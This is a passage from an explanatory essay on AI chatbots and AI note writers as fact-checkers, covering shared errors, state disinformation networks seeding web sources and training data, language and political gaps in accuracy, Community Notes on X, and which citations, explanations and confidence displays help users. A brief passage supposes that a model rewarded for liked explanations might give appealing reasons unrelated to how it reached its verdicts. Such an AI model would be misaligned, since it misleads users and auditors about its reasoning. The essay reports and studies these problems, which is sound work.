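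The participants who believed ChatGPT's wrong verdicts are a harder case. They had a headline and perhaps some background knowledge. When ChatGPT judged a headline false, it was right 82% of the time, but nobody had told the participants this. Like Ben, anyone who simply assumed ChatGPT was reliable followed a policy that happened to be fairly good, but had no good reason to think it was.

People can also reasonably skip a check that would have caught the error. Suppose a verdict is 90% likely to be right and a two-minute search would settle the question. The search has a one in ten chance of correcting a mistake, so it is worth doing if the mistake would cause more than 20 minutes of trouble. A mistake about a celebrity's age probably wouldn't. Amina should call the library before driving half an hour to return some books somewhere else, because the drive would be unnecessary if the library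 post is false. And someone with cancer who has just read that ginger works better than chemotherapy should check, however often the chatbot has been right before.

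## How do a verifier's errors and biases spread?

Suppose a million readers all use one verifier, which gives the wrong verdict on 10% of claims. If it wrongly rates the library post as true, it misleads all of them. If the same readers were instead split evenly among 100 verifiers that were wrong just as often but made their errors independently, about ten would get the library post wrong. Those ten would mislead about 100,000 readers, and the other 900,000 would be able to correct them.

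The total number of mistaken beliefs is about the same with one verifier as with a hundred. Over 1,000 claims, the single verifier misleads a million people 100 times, while the hundred verifiers mislead about 100,000 people 1,000 times. But the chance that 20 or more of the hundred are wrong about any given claim is about 1 in 500. With a hundred verifiers, a misled reader who asks another reader at random will hear the right answer about 89% of the time, whereas she will never hear it if everyone uses the same verifier.

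Algorithmic monoculture is the dependence of many people on one algorithm, or on several that fail together. The name comes from farming, where a disease that kills one plant can kill a whole field of the same crop. Monoculture can still be the better choice. If one shared verifier were wrong on 5% of claims, and a hundred separate verifiers were each wrong on 10%, the shared one would cause half as many mistaken beliefs. Its owner could also fix an error for everyone at once, but the danger is that nobody notices the error.

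Real verifiers fall between the two cases. Models from different companies share many of their errors, so a variety of chatbots gives less protection than the calculation implies. But a single chatbot doesn't always give all its users the same wrong answer. Grok, for example, gave different users conflicting answers about the video of the bombed airport.

### False stories in the sources

A chatbot that searches the web can pick up an error somebody planted there. Suppose fifty websites repeat the library rumor and only the council's site denies it. A search for the rumor's wording will mostly return pages that repeat it, and every chatbot that runs such a search may get much the same results.

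A Moscow-based network of websites called Pravda seems to exploit this. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), and NewsGuard believes the network aims to influence chatbots' answers rather than persuade readers directly.

In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested how well chatbots resist such stories. According to Huo, they took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, wrote a neutral and a leading question about each, and put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had shelled it, and every chatbot rejected the premise. On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time.

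NPR also ran the questions through four search engines. It counted a page of results as a failure if the only relevant links repeated the false story, and an AI answer as a failure if it didn't challenge the story at all. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The comparison favored the search engines, because a page passed if it had one good link among several bad ones, even though a user would still have had to pick the good one.

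The AI summaries above search results failed to debunk false stories more often than the links below them did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. People see these summaries without asking for a verdict, and Google's users can't turn them off. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers still offered useful context and links. The test used only 15 stories, all of them false, so it didn't measure false alarms.

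The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines listed them, so they didn't succeed by avoiding bad sources. Sometimes they succeeded by judging the sources. When the testers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the figures appeared to come from Chinese state media. But Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed than when it succeeded.

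How far errors spread seems to depend largely on what other sources are available. Huo cites a working paper by Morgan Wack, which found that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data, so corrections can spread through training data just as falsehoods can.

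Slanted material can enter the training data too. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) cites a *Nature* study of a widely used training dataset. Almost a quarter of the dataset's content about Chinese political leaders and institutions substantially overlapped with phrasing from state-coordinated media. Users can't detect this influence by checking a chatbot's links, because its wording may not come from any of the linked pages.

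### When one verdict feeds another

In October 2025, MSNBC showed footage of a large "No Kings" protest in Boston against President Trump. An AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle drafted a community note claiming that the footage dated from 2017. The note's links didn't support this, according to PolitiFact (2025), and five local television stations had shown similar footage of the protest.

The raters never approved the note, so the public never saw it under the post. But Grok told users that the footage was from 2017, Thomas Copeland of the BBC's verification team reported at the time. The team concluded that Grok had apparently taken the claim from the unapproved note, according to The Alaska Current (2025). Screenshots of the note also spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them for a post he later deleted, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).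 The AI account eventually corrected itself.

The human check worked in this case, but it only controlled what appeared under the post and couldn't stop Grok from reading a rejected draft. Anyone who saw both the note and Grok's reply might reasonably have taken them for two sources, although Grok had probably just repeated the note.

It is unclear how often one AI verdict feeds another in this way, but X has deliberately made past verdicts an input to new ones. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe the Community Writer, an AI note writer that X's own team built. Requests such as "@grok is this true?" help determine which posts it considers, and a model trained on which earlier posts received helpful notes then picks the promising ones. Two versions of Grok draft the notes, one of them trained on what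 people had found helpful in the past. A filter then compares each draft with the writer's 100 most recent successes and 100 of its recent failures. This process should make a kind of mistake rarer if raters have caught it before, but could make it more common if they have approved it.

Reusing a verdict is often sensible. If a fact-checker has already called the council about the library rumor, the next verifier doesn't need to call again. But copies of a wrong verdict may remain after the fact-checker corrects the original.

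### Errors that cluster by language

As with detectors of AI-made text, an overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. If a verifier is wrong on 8% of claims for 900,000 readers who use English and 28% for 100,000 who use another language, its overall error rate is 10%.

Lin and Blachez measured a gap of this kind in July 2026. They tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that Chinese state media or pro-China accounts had spread. When they asked the kinds of questions that ordinary users ask, the chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% of the time in Mandarin. The subject mattered even more than the language:

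| Target of the false claims | Repeated in English | Repeated in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| The West | 15% | 25% |
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |

Lin and Blachez suggest that Chinese state media dominate the sources because international media cover little of Taiwan's local news. When answering in English, Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition against their president, but in Mandarin it confirmed the story and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency.

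The figures for individual chatbots are much less reliable, because each chatbot answered only 20 of these questions per language. Meta's chatbot repeated false claims 10% of the time in English and 25% in Mandarin, or two answers versus five. Three of the 11 chatbots did worse in English.

A chatbot's country of origin may also matter. NewsGuard later tested seven Chinese chatbots, which failed to debunk pro-China claims 53% of the time, according to Mediaweek (2026). That figure isn't directly comparable with the 33%, because a chatbot can fail to debunk a claim without repeating it.

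Chatbots aren't always more accurate in English. Euronews describes a test by the French newspaper *Les Echos* in which Mistral's chatbot repeated false information about France, its president and his wife 58% of the time in English but only 31% in French. Mistral blamed differences between versions of its assistant with and without web search. Another possible reason is that the French press covers French politics more thoroughly. If so, it may help to ask about an event in the language of the place where it happened, provided the press there is reasonably free.

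### Political bias or a real difference?

Grok and Perplexity may rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often, as Renault and colleagues found, because the bots are biased or because more of those posts are false. Suppose a verifier flags 42% of the posts by party A and 58% of the posts by party B. Either explanation can produce exactly these figures:

| Explanation | Party | Posts that are false | False posts flagged | True posts flagged | All posts flagged |
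|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference | A | 40% | 90% | 10% | 42% |
| Real difference | B | 60% | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| Bias | A | 50% | 80% | 4% | 42% |
| Bias | B | 50% | 90% | 26% | 58% |

Researchers need to know which posts are false to tell which explanation is right, and the two parties may not agree on who should judge that. The similar pattern in human ratings is some evidence of a real difference, but it could also arise if the bots and the human raters shared a bias. The posts that bots rate may also not be typical of what either party's supporters write, because people ask about posts they doubt.

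Even when a verifier has equal error rates for both parties, its flags can be less reliable for one of them. In the "real difference" rows, 14% of party A's flagged posts are true, compared with 7% of party B's. If two groups post falsehoods at different rates, a verifier that raises any false alarms can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable flags for them. Supporters of each party could therefore cite a correct figure as proof of bias against them.

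The results of direct tests of political bias depend heavily on the questions. Issues & Insights (2026), an opinion site, reports on a 100-question test in which Grok gave more falsehoods from the political right than from the left, while every other chatbot did the opposite. One question asked what share of American households with children have a child who goes hungry on an average day. All the chatbots correctly chose "less than 1%". If the question had asked about a whole year, the correct answer would be higher, and the people who got it wrong might be those who play down child hunger instead of those who exaggerate it. A test that depends on such choices about what to ask is weak evidence of which way a chatbot leans.

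If Grok's errors do lean right and other chatbots' lean left, having several chatbots will correct fewer errors than the opening calculation implies. That calculation depends on misled readers meeting people who use other verifiers. But people who ask Grok for fact-checks lean Republican and those who ask Perplexity lean Democratic, so each group may mostly hear its own verifier's mistakes.

### Doubted truths that nobody confirms

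A Community Note under a post can correct a verifier that missed a falsehood in the post, but not one that wrongly called the post false, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading. When Grok wrongly claimed that a photograph of a girl seeking food in Gaza was an old picture from Syria, no note under the photograph could have confirmed that it was authentic. A note could correct Grok's reply instead, but that hardly ever happens. Among 5,384 replies that Wack and Warren examined, one had a displayed note.

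The study examines how often people doubt true posts and how correction systems respond. It took a 10% random sample of replies that asked Grok questions such as "is this true?" and matched the questioned posts to X's public record of community notes. Excluding replies and posts that were no longer online left 29,294 posts. Grok gave a verdict of "true" or "false" on 19,042 of them, and 51.4% of those verdicts were "true". The share varied little by subject, from 49.4% for religion and identity to 58.3% for science and climate.

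Only 3.3% of these posts had a displayed Community Note, and 84.4% had no note at all. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes saying that a questioned post was not misleading, which made up more than a quarter of all the notes on the questioned posts. X displayed none of these notes, although 60.6% of their ratings were "helpful", compared with 50.0% for notes that called a post misleading.

In 2022, X stopped giving a status to notes that confirmed a post, explaining that raters often thought the post didn't need a note. Wack and Warren found that raters gave this reason in 11.2% of that year's unhelpful ratings of confirming notes, compared with 49.4% for notes that called a post misleading. X later resumed giving confirming notes a status, but they still can't earn the "helpful" status required for display.

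Professional fact-checkers also confirm few claims, though no rule stops them from confirming more. In a collection of almost 116,000 verdicts from 39 organizations, 8% were "true", and that share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. The exception was Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or no and rated 73.7% of the claims it checked as true.

The 51.4% figure is the share of posts that Grok rated true, which may differ from the share that were actually true. If Grok misjudged 10% of true posts and 10% of false ones, the actual share would be about 52%. But if it judged every true post correctly and rated 30% of the false ones true, the actual share would be only 31%. If it caught every false post but rated 30% of the true ones false, the actual share would be 73%. Using Perplexity's verdicts as the standard gives 50.2%, which is only partly reassuring because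 chatbots share errors.

The figure also leaves out "mixed" verdicts. Of all the posts it answered, Grok called 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% mixed, and declined to judge the rest. Another 11.5% of the questioned posts had disappeared by the time the researchers collected them. If false posts were more likely to disappear, the share of true posts among those that remained is too high. None of this affects the finding about Community Notes, because X's rule hides confirming notes however accurate Grok is.

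People who doubt a true post need a way to confirm it. Wack and Warren cite an analysis of 67 articles that found people are worse at recognizing true news than false news. They also cite experiments in which warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe headlines without warnings. In other experiments they cite, efforts against misinformation made people doubt accurate information too. The absence of a label can therefore lead people to believe a false post or doubt a true one. Labeling posts as confirmed could cause a different problem, because an accurate post can still be misleading in context.

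Chatbots fill some of this gap because they answer whatever people ask. That is an advantage over Community Notes for the person asking, though Wack and Warren didn't observe whether people believed the answers.

### Does using a verifier weaken people's own judgment?

In the opening calculation, 900,000 readers could correct the other 100,000. In practice, correction also requires people who can still recognize a falsehood when no verifier is available.

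Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people over four weeks. At each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news pictures with headlines were real or fake. They then discussed the same four with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone. Participants were about 21 percentage points more accurate with the chatbot than before they used it. But on the new items they judged alone, they were 15.3 points less accurate in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of this decline came from failing to spot fakes.

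The study had no control group that did the same tasks without AI, so it can't show that the chatbot caused the decline. Participants may have been bored or tired by the end of the last session. A better measure of lasting skill is how they did at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot that day. By that measure they were 6.8 points worse in week 4 than in week 0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rani and colleagues accept that short-term dependence or fatigue may explain at least part of the larger drop.

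The 21-point gain also has limits. Before the study, the researchers removed the six of 55 items that the chatbot had misjudged, so the gain shows what happens when people talk to an AI that is nearly always right. Of the 105 people who began the study, 28 dropped out and another 10 failed attention checks. Participants agreed with the chatbot more often as the weeks went by, which was reasonable given its accuracy.

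The results suggest that a month of persuasion by a chatbot didn't teach people to spot fakes. A different kind of conversation might teach them. Participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to detect more fakes on their own afterward, but Rani and colleagues looked at many conversational strategies, so this result may be due to chance.

### Community Notes after Grok

People also need to be willing to check. In a working paper that Indicator summarizes, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used three months of data from before Grok's launch on X to predict how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, requests for notes, active contributors, notes and ratings all fell significantly below the prediction.

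Something else may have caused the fall, since a three-month trend doesn't reliably predict the next three months. Renault and colleagues also saw a substantial drop in the number of proposed notes, but they don't claim that Grok caused it. Bobek and colleagues found little overlap between the posts that people ask Grok about and those that receive notes, so for most of the posts in their sample, Grok probably didn't replace a note that somebody would otherwise have written. Grok could still have led volunteers to stop contributing if they used to enjoy being the ones to answer.

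AI writers have since taken over much of the work. The following figures are shares of the notes that the public sees:

| Period | Writers | Share of displayed notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Eight AI accounts | 5–10% | Columbia Journalism Review |
| December 2025 | All AI accounts | About 11% | Indicator |
| Early January 2026 | All AI accounts | About 18% | Indicator |
| Early to mid-May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% | Indicator |
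| June 2026 | The Community Writer alone | 52% | Miller and colleagues |

Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, argue that AI adds to what volunteers do. The daily number of displayed notes has risen by 86% since AI writers joined. In June, 42% of the posts with a displayed note had notes only from AI writers, and 30% had notes only from people. But we can't tell from these shares what volunteers would have written without the AI. Volunteers who see a good note on a post have little reason to write another, and those who have left the program won't write any.

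AI-written notes aren't clearly worse than human ones. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13.07% of one AI writer's notes earned "helpful" status and 1.12% earned "not helpful" status, compared with 18.02% and 4.13% of human notes. The AI's notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, which makes both outcomes less likely. Human note-writing was never very evenly spread, either. From 2024 on, the most active 1% of contributors wrote 36% of all helpful notes, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025).

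Still, those authors were many different people, whereas the Community Writer relies on two versions of Grok. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* explains that since February 2026, Grok has also drafted the "collaborative notes" that contributors then refine. So if a reader doubts Grok's reply and finds a displayed note that agrees with it, both may have come from closely related models.

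The main protection against a shared error is that people still decide which notes the public sees. Suppose an AI writer drafts 1,000 notes, of which 100 are wrong, and raters approve 10% of the correct notes and 2% of the wrong ones. The public will see 90 correct notes and 2 wrong ones. If less careful raters approved 6% of the wrong notes, the public would see 6 of them, and the share of displayed notes that are wrong would rise from about 2% to about 6%, even though the AI was just as accurate. Zhou and Hou's finding that ratings declined is at least as worrying as their finding that people wrote fewer notes, because AI can supply more notes but X still relies on volunteers to rate them.

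## Which kinds of transparency help?

A verifier can cite sources, explain its verdict, state how confident it is or come with published error rates. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers in early 2026 named or linked a source, so companies could disclose much more. But extra information can make a verdict more convincing without making it easier to tell whether the verdict is right.

Transparency helps a user if it widens the gap between how often she accepts right verdicts and how often she accepts wrong ones. Suppose she accepts 70% of both. If links to sources raise both rates to 85%, she has only become more trusting. She is better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones if the links raise her acceptance of right verdicts to 85% and of wrong ones to only 75%. A warning that lowers her acceptance of right verdicts to 65% and of wrong ones to 30% would also help.

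A feature can fail this test and still make people more accurate. If the verifier is right about 90 of 100 claims, raising acceptance of both right and wrong verdicts from 70% to 85% means people accept 13.5 more right verdicts and 1.5 more wrong ones. But a slogan such as "trusted by millions" might have the same effect, and it would raise acceptance just as much for a bad verifier.

### Citations

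Many people trust an answer more when it has links, even if the links are invalid. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with 4,927 Americans, using answers from Google's AI summaries. Some participants saw the answers with reference links, and the researchers randomly varied whether those links were valid or invalid (for example, broken or invented). Invalid links increased participants' trust in the answers and their willingness to share them as much as valid links did.

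Li and Aral varied the links but not the accuracy of the answers, so their experiment doesn't apply the test directly. Still, a reader who trusts invented links can't be using them to find errors. She also can't judge a chatbot's accuracy by how often it gives citations. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), chatbots' citation rates varied considerably but didn't correspond to their accuracy.

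Citations seem to work better when they link directly to the step that might be wrong. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), participants judged a chatbot's claims about data. Some were given citations that opened a window with the analysis behind each claim. They tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who got no explanation. For incorrect claims, the citations also worked better than showing people the program code, presumably because the window was easier to read.

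### What 46 physicians did with citations

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied physicians who had to read an AI's citations. They built CORA, an assistant that searches medical texts and lists the passages behind its answer. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own.

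The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. How they responded to CORA depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported its answer:

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's answer when it was right and she was wrong | Kept her answer when she was right and CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
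| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians saw apparent support, they were 43 points more likely to adopt a right answer, but 57 points more likely to give up their own right answer when CORA was wrong. Apparent support therefore doesn't help when people take it at face value.

The right-hand column rests on only 48 decisions. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its true size could be quite different. The gap also doesn't show that the citations changed anyone's mind, because the physicians themselves judged whether a passage offered support, and nobody assigned support at random. A physician who already doubted her answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch. Because no group saw CORA's answers without citations, the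 experiment can't show how much of the rise in accuracy came from the citations. Some of it may have come from thinking about the question a second time.

The physicians were right to treat support as evidence. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions. CORA correctly answered 92.9% of the questions for which most of them saw a supportive citation, and 65.8% of the rest. Apparent support was therefore about 1.9 times as likely when CORA was right as when it was wrong. That makes it useful evidence, but much weaker than the evidence in the earlier examples, which had a likelihood ratio of 9.

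The physicians also missed more correct answers through too much skepticism than through too much trust. They failed to adopt 61 right answers from CORA and gave up 17 of their own right answers when CORA was wrong. Even in the 75 cases where they saw no support and either they or CORA was right, CORA was right in 50. The published counts imply that physicians who adopted every CORA answer would have been right 87.5% of the time.

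Chanda and colleagues worry most about passages that discuss the right disease or drug without establishing the answer. They propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with a passage that supports the answer, one that only matches the topic, one that contradicts the answer, or no passage. This would show whether apparent support itself makes people defer.

### Explanations and the cost of checking

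In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) applied nearly the same test to fact-checking. They gave AI verdicts on eight claims to 208 people, who chose for each claim whether to use the verdict or do more research. Everyone saw how certain the AI was and could open two evidence documents. Some also got an explanation of the verdict, and others got an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

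| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Of the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |

Participants could tell right verdicts from wrong ones to some extent, but the explanations made no clear difference to how well they did this. They still found the explanations more helpful than no explanation, so a company that only surveyed its users might wrongly conclude that the explanations were working.

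In the study by Warren and colleagues, 64% of participants opened both evidence documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies they cite, 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. The documents were on the same screen, which probably helped. Explanations seem to have replaced some of this reading, since 83% of people opened everything in the group without explanations, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Because every group had the documents, the experiment can't show how much they improved people's decisions.

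Explanations may help mainly when they make answers easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarizes five earlier studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. A chatbot that quotes one sentence from the council's notice and links to it lets the reader check the answer in ten seconds. If it summarizes eight studies of a weedkiller, checking the summary could take longer than finding a public health agency's conclusion.

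An explanation that is hard to check could do harm. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with reasoning puzzles. People who saw a language model's explanations agreed with 84.2% of its right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong ones. People who saw its probabilities instead of explanations agreed with 75.8% and recovered from 37.5%. These differences could be due to chance. All the groups with AI help did far better than people working alone, and the extra information didn't clearly add to that benefit.

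People's expectations of machines also affect how they respond to an explanation. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 291 American adults to see fact-checks that came from either an AI or human fact-checkers, and that either cited information contradicting the post, pointed to suspicious wording, or gave no reason. According to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, participants trusted the AI more to scan for warning signs and humans more to piece evidence together. They thought of machines as objective but lacking human judgment, and the effects of these two views on trust roughly canceled out.

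Participants better understood explanations that cited evidence than explanations about wording, but the evidence-based ones were also more likely to remind them that an algorithm lacks human judgment. Liao and colleagues report on trust and understanding but not on whether people accepted more right verdicts than wrong ones, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of explanation passes the test. A reader could at least use the cited evidence to find out whether the libraries are closed, which she couldn't learn from being told that a post has angry wording.

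### Stated confidence

People respond to confidence labels even when the labels are meaningless. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 Americans a chatbot's answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a drug. Some saw a right answer and others a wrong one. Most also saw a sign of high or low confidence, assigned at random. On a five-point scale, people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. They also rated right answers 3.77 and wrong answers 3.62, so the label affected ratings about as much as correctness did.

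High-confidence labels raised people's ratings of both right and wrong answers. They couldn't have helped people tell the two apart, because they were unrelated to which answers were right. A real verifier's labels might help if it marks right verdicts "high" more often than wrong ones. Suppose people accept 80% of verdicts marked "high confidence" and 50% of those marked "low". If a verifier marks 90% of its right verdicts "high" but only 40% of its wrong ones, people will accept 77% of the right verdicts and 62% of the wrong ones. If it marks 90% of both "high", they will accept 77% of both.

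*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports an experiment in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI picked one that the person couldn't see. Another 210 people then judged the AI's moves from its messages. With the AI's ordinary messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell them from right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the piece to the messages, and expressed doubt on the wrong moves only. Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36%, while people still accepted 74% of the right ones.

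The researchers used the answer key to decide where to express doubt, which no real verifier could do. The AI's own uncertainty was barely better than chance at picking out wrong moves, and when the researchers used that instead, the doubts could do more harm than good. A company that wants to display its model's confidence should therefore first test whether that confidence is lower when the model is wrong.

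A more detailed display isn't necessarily better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered medical questions with the help of a model that was wrong half the time. Highlighting the words the model had low confidence in made people agree with it more. Showing a separate score for each step of its reasoning made them do fewer web searches and open fewer links. No display reliably improved accuracy. Li and Aral found that highlighting lowered trust whether the model's confidence was high or low.

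One problem with confidence scores is that people interpret them differently. When Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or how closely the answer matched its source. One assumed that a very confident AI had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. A statement such as "Of the last 1,000 verdicts with this label, 870 were right" would be harder to misread.

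### Published error rates

A verifier's overall error rate can help people choose between verifiers. Separate error rates for each subject can also help them decide which of a verifier's verdicts to accept. Suppose a verifier correctly judges 95% of settled political claims and 60% of war photographs, and a user asks about 80 claims and 20 photographs. The verifier will be right 88 times. If she knows only its overall accuracy of 88%, she may well accept every verdict, including the 12 wrong ones. If she knows both rates, she can set aside the verdicts on photographs without reading any sources or understanding how the verifier works. She will then accept 76 of the 88 right verdicts and only 4 of the 12 wrong ones.

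New users would also learn from published rates what they otherwise learn only by being misled. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people tended to rely heavily on any model from the start, and relied on it less only after feedback showed that it was wrong. In one experiment, they trusted models 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

Whether people would pay attention to the figures is less certain. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied more on systems that researchers had described as more accurate. But Poelitz and colleagues cite work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's decisions were affected more by the accuracy they had seen for themselves than by the system's stated confidence. An error rate on a website that few users visit will probably have little effect, but one shown beside the verdict, such as "wrong about 4 in 10 war photographs",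 has a better chance of influencing them.

### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Users can also get more from a verdict by judging the claim themselves first. *Beyond AI advice* compares two ways of combining people and AI, using more than 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets. In the usual way, people see the AI's answer and then decide. In the alternative, a person and the AI decide separately, and a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks any tie. The alternative was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

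Most of this gain seems to come from accepting the AI's answer more often. When people disagreed with the AI and then saw its answer, they switched to it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong, a gap of 14 points. The tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, a gap of 18 points. Accepting the AI's answer more often raised accuracy overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. When it was wrong, the tiebreaker method was about 12 points less accurate than giving people advice.

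The method also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, which a newsroom can arrange more easily than someone scrolling through X. A lone user can still write down her own answer before seeing the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog*, making people do this has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, at least in one-off decisions. But three measures of this general kind, meant to make people think before they accept advice, failed in an experiment where 373 participants judged patients' risk of violence. People may also dislike the extra work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reviews earlier research in which stricter versions improved decisions but made systems less pleasant to use.

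### Two philosophers' doubts about disclosure

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that more openness doesn't necessarily lead to better-placed trust. Institutions can publish large amounts of information that the public can't sort or assess, and people who know that everything they write will become public may be less candid. She thinks the aim should be trust in people and institutions that deserve it, which requires evidence that ordinary people can use. The invalid links in Li and Aral's study are an example of disclosure that looks like such evidence but isn't.

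In *Transparency Is Surveillance*, C. Thi Nguyen worries about how disclosure affects experts. An expert's real reasons may make sense only to other experts, so if she has to justify herself to the public, she may invent reasons that outsiders will accept, or do only what she can justify to them. Nguyen accepts that transparency can expose corruption and bias, but he thinks it can also deprive the public of some of the benefit of expertise.

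If a company rewards a model for explanations that users like, the model might learn to write appealing explanations that have little to do with how it reached its verdicts, or to choose evidence that is easy to quote over better evidence that isn't. Scoring verdicts against what later happened avoids much of this, since nobody has to judge the model's reasons. But few users have time to do that, so most would need someone else to do it.

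### What outside examiners need

An examiner needs to test the same product the public uses, because a version reached through an API may perform differently, as Grok's did. The examiner also needs about 384 claims to measure an error rate of around 10% to within three percentage points. Doing this for ten subjects in each of ten languages would take about 38,400 claims. A company could make that impossible by limiting how many questions an outsider can ask.

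Reporting error rates separately for each language helps because a high rate in one language could otherwise go unnoticed. Companies can also help by showing examiners what users ask, with personal details removed. Otherwise, an examiner may test hundreds of famous rumors while users mostly ask about last night's news.

A version history shows which results are still current. It should include changes to search tools and instructions as well as to the model. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), a study of Icelandic news sources, found that small differences in how the researchers ran an AI assistant changed which outlets it cited. In public use, the assistant drew heavily on the radio station Útvarp Saga and never cited the public broadcaster RÚV. In the researchers' own runs, Útvarp Saga was a marginal source.

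The same study shows why examiners need both the operating instructions and a way to test whether the assistant follows them. The instructions included a list of trusted websites. The list doubled the share of citations from those sites, but about four in five citations still came from elsewhere. Someone who read only the instructions would have judged the sources much too favorably.

Examiners also need to know who owns the verifier and who funds it, including advertisers and partners. They can then compare its errors on claims that embarrass its owners or funders with its errors on similar claims about others.

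Full Fact's benchmark shows that outsiders can evaluate chatbots without special access. The charity scores them on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, and it publishes its questions and the models' answers. Anyone can therefore check the scoring, but companies can also train their models on the questions, so the charity will need new ones. Full Fact also wants independent auditors who can see inside the systems. It cites the chief executive of Microsoft AI, who told the BBC that there is now broad agreement on the need for such auditors and that they can't come from within the companies.

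### European rules and fact-checkers' codes

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives examiners some of what they need. It requires the largest platforms to undergo an independent audit every year and to give approved researchers access to certain data. The audits check whether a platform meets its legal duties and don't measure how often its chatbot is right. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

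The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and to mark AI-made content so that software can recognize it. Makers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation for regulators. None of these rules requires a company to publish how often its chatbot calls true claims false or false claims true.

The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) has a code for professional fact-checkers. It asks members to be nonpartisan, to disclose their sources, funding and methods, and to correct mistakes openly, and outside assessors check whether they comply. An AI company could adopt most of this. Corrections would be the hardest part, because a chatbot's wrong answer may be in a private conversation that the user never reopens.

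*The future of fact checking in the algorithmic society* describes two networks that, like the IFCN, claim to recognize good fact-checkers, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network and the Global Fact-Checking Network. Russian organizations, including the state news agency TASS, set up the global network. Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, warns that authoritarian states are increasingly taking over the methods and language of fact-checking for their own purposes. Membership in a network is therefore useful only to readers who already have some reason to trust that network.

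### Williams's case for competing human intermediaries

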